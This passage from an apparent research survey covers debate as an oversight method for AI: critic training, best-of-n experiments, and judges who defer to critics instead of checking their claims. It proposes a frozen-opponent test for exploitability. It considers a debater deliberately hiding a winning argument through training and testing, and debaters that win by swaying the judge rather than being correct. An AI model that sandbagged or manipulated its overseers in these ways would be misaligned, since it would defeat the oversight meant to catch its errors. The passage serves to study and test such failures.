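One appendix describes an experiment that looks similar, in which the team froze a proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. But the proposer was a standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model without debate training, and the critic was rewarded for accuracy, not for beating the proposer. The critic learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in one version of the experiment, but improved only slowly in the other, where it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The critic could therefore recognise many errors that it could not easily get the judge to accept. In such cases, improving the judge might help more than moving the debaters closer to equilibrium.

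### Whether the critic needs training

The evidence is mixed on whether an untrained critic protects the judge as well as a trained one. If it does, the benefit of debate may not depend on reaching an equilibrium.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by choosing among many samples. For each of 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every solution with each of its critiques. Choosing solutions that scored well simulated a better-trained proposer, and choosing critiques that lowered the score simulated a better-trained critic.

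On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic largely fixed this and also helped with the formal proofs. Choosing the strongest critiques did not improve accuracy further by a statistically significant amount. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

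This method cost about $500 per question, which is cheap compared with a large training run. It approximates a best response only among arguments that the model already produces. If a decisive critique appears once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 50 critiques would include it only about 5% of the time, but training on many similar questions might make it common. Sampling also cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and then uses on others. Arcadia Alignment does not consider its results conclusive on whether training the critic is useful.

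Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in preliminary runs. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than training on the judge's verdicts alone, and they consider it essential to train the critic together with the proposer. The results could differ because a proposer that trains for many steps can learn to exploit a frozen critic, while one that chooses among 50 solutions has little opportunity to do so. But the two experiments also used different models, judges and tasks.

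*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an untrained critic helps. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

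Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no clear effect in the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy but in only 16–31% under debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion.

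The gains came mainly from the critic's first message, and later replies made almost no difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues trained none of the models. But it is still useful to check the two conditions before attacking a trained debater. If the judge does not check arguments, the attack will mostly measure which debater is better at swaying the judge.

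### Training one debater against a frozen opponent

Buhl and colleagues suggest a test much closer to the Go attacks. After debate training, developers freeze Alice, the debater that proposes answers, and track Alice's reward while they keep training Bob, the debater that challenges those answers. If Alice's reward does not fall much, they count this as evidence that Alice was not deliberately avoiding successful strategies.

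A clear fall would show that the pair had not reached equilibrium, but not why. Bob may have had too little training to find good arguments, or he may have avoided them on purpose. Alice's policy may also have a weakness that the old Bob never exploited.

A steady reward is harder to interpret, because if Bob continues from his existing weights, he may still almost never try the winning argument. If he was hiding an argument during debate training, he could keep hiding it during the test.

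None of the debate experiments described here includes this test. The attacks by Kirchner and colleagues are the closest equivalent, but they targeted verifiers trained on known answers, and the attackers did not debate anyone.

### A full version of the test

A full version could use a set-up like that of Kenton and colleagues, where the answers are known but debate training does not use them. Once progress has levelled off, researchers would freeze the proposer, the critic and the judge, then proceed as follows:

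1. **Train new critics against the frozen proposer.** One could continue from the existing critic, another from an early checkpoint, a third from the model before debate training, and a fourth from a different family of models. At least one should receive the correct answers during training, as Kim and Lee's sneaky translator did, so that it does not have to discover the proposer's errors unaided.
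2. **Train new proposers against the frozen critic** from a similar range of starting points.
3. **Keep the same rules**, including word limits, and measure the results on problems that the attackers have not trained on.
4. **Attack an earlier, weaker pair by the same method**, to check that the method can find weaknesses.
5. **Report the results at several budgets**, such as 1%, 5% and 15% of the compute used for debate training, and include unsuccessful runs.

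Reports of an attack's compute should also give a total that includes pretraining. An attacker that starts from a pretrained language model benefits from an enormous amount of earlier training, which the first Go adversaries did not have. Counting only the additional compute shows how much a developer who already has such a model would need for the attack, but not how much the attack would take from scratch.

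The proposer and critic have different roles, but the exploitability formula still applies because their rewards always add up to 1. Suppose the frozen proposer wins 72.5% of the judge's votes against the frozen critic. A new proposer wins 80% against that critic, and a new critic wins 40% against the frozen proposer, up from the frozen critic's 27.5%. The pair's exploitability is then at least (0.80 + 0.40)/2 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is also the average of the two gains, 7.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

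The known answers can be used to separate better criticism from exploitation of the judge. Suppose the frozen proposer is right on 75% of the problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. This gives the 72.5% in the example. A new critic that exposed every wrong solution and changed nothing else would reduce the proposer's share to 67.5%. In the example the share falls to 60%, so at least 7.5 points of the critic's 12.5-point gain must come from correct solutions that the judge now rejects. A similar check on the new proposer would show whether it wins more often because it solves more problems or because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers.

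Such a test could detect large weaknesses with a realistic number of debates. If individual results have a standard deviation of 0.5, then averaging 10,000 debates gives a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to detect a gain of a few percentage points. The theorem for prover–estimator debate requires far more precision. In the earlier example, even a guarantee of 50% correct answers allowed a possible gain of at most 0.0002, and measuring a score with a standard error of 0.0001 would take 25 million debates.
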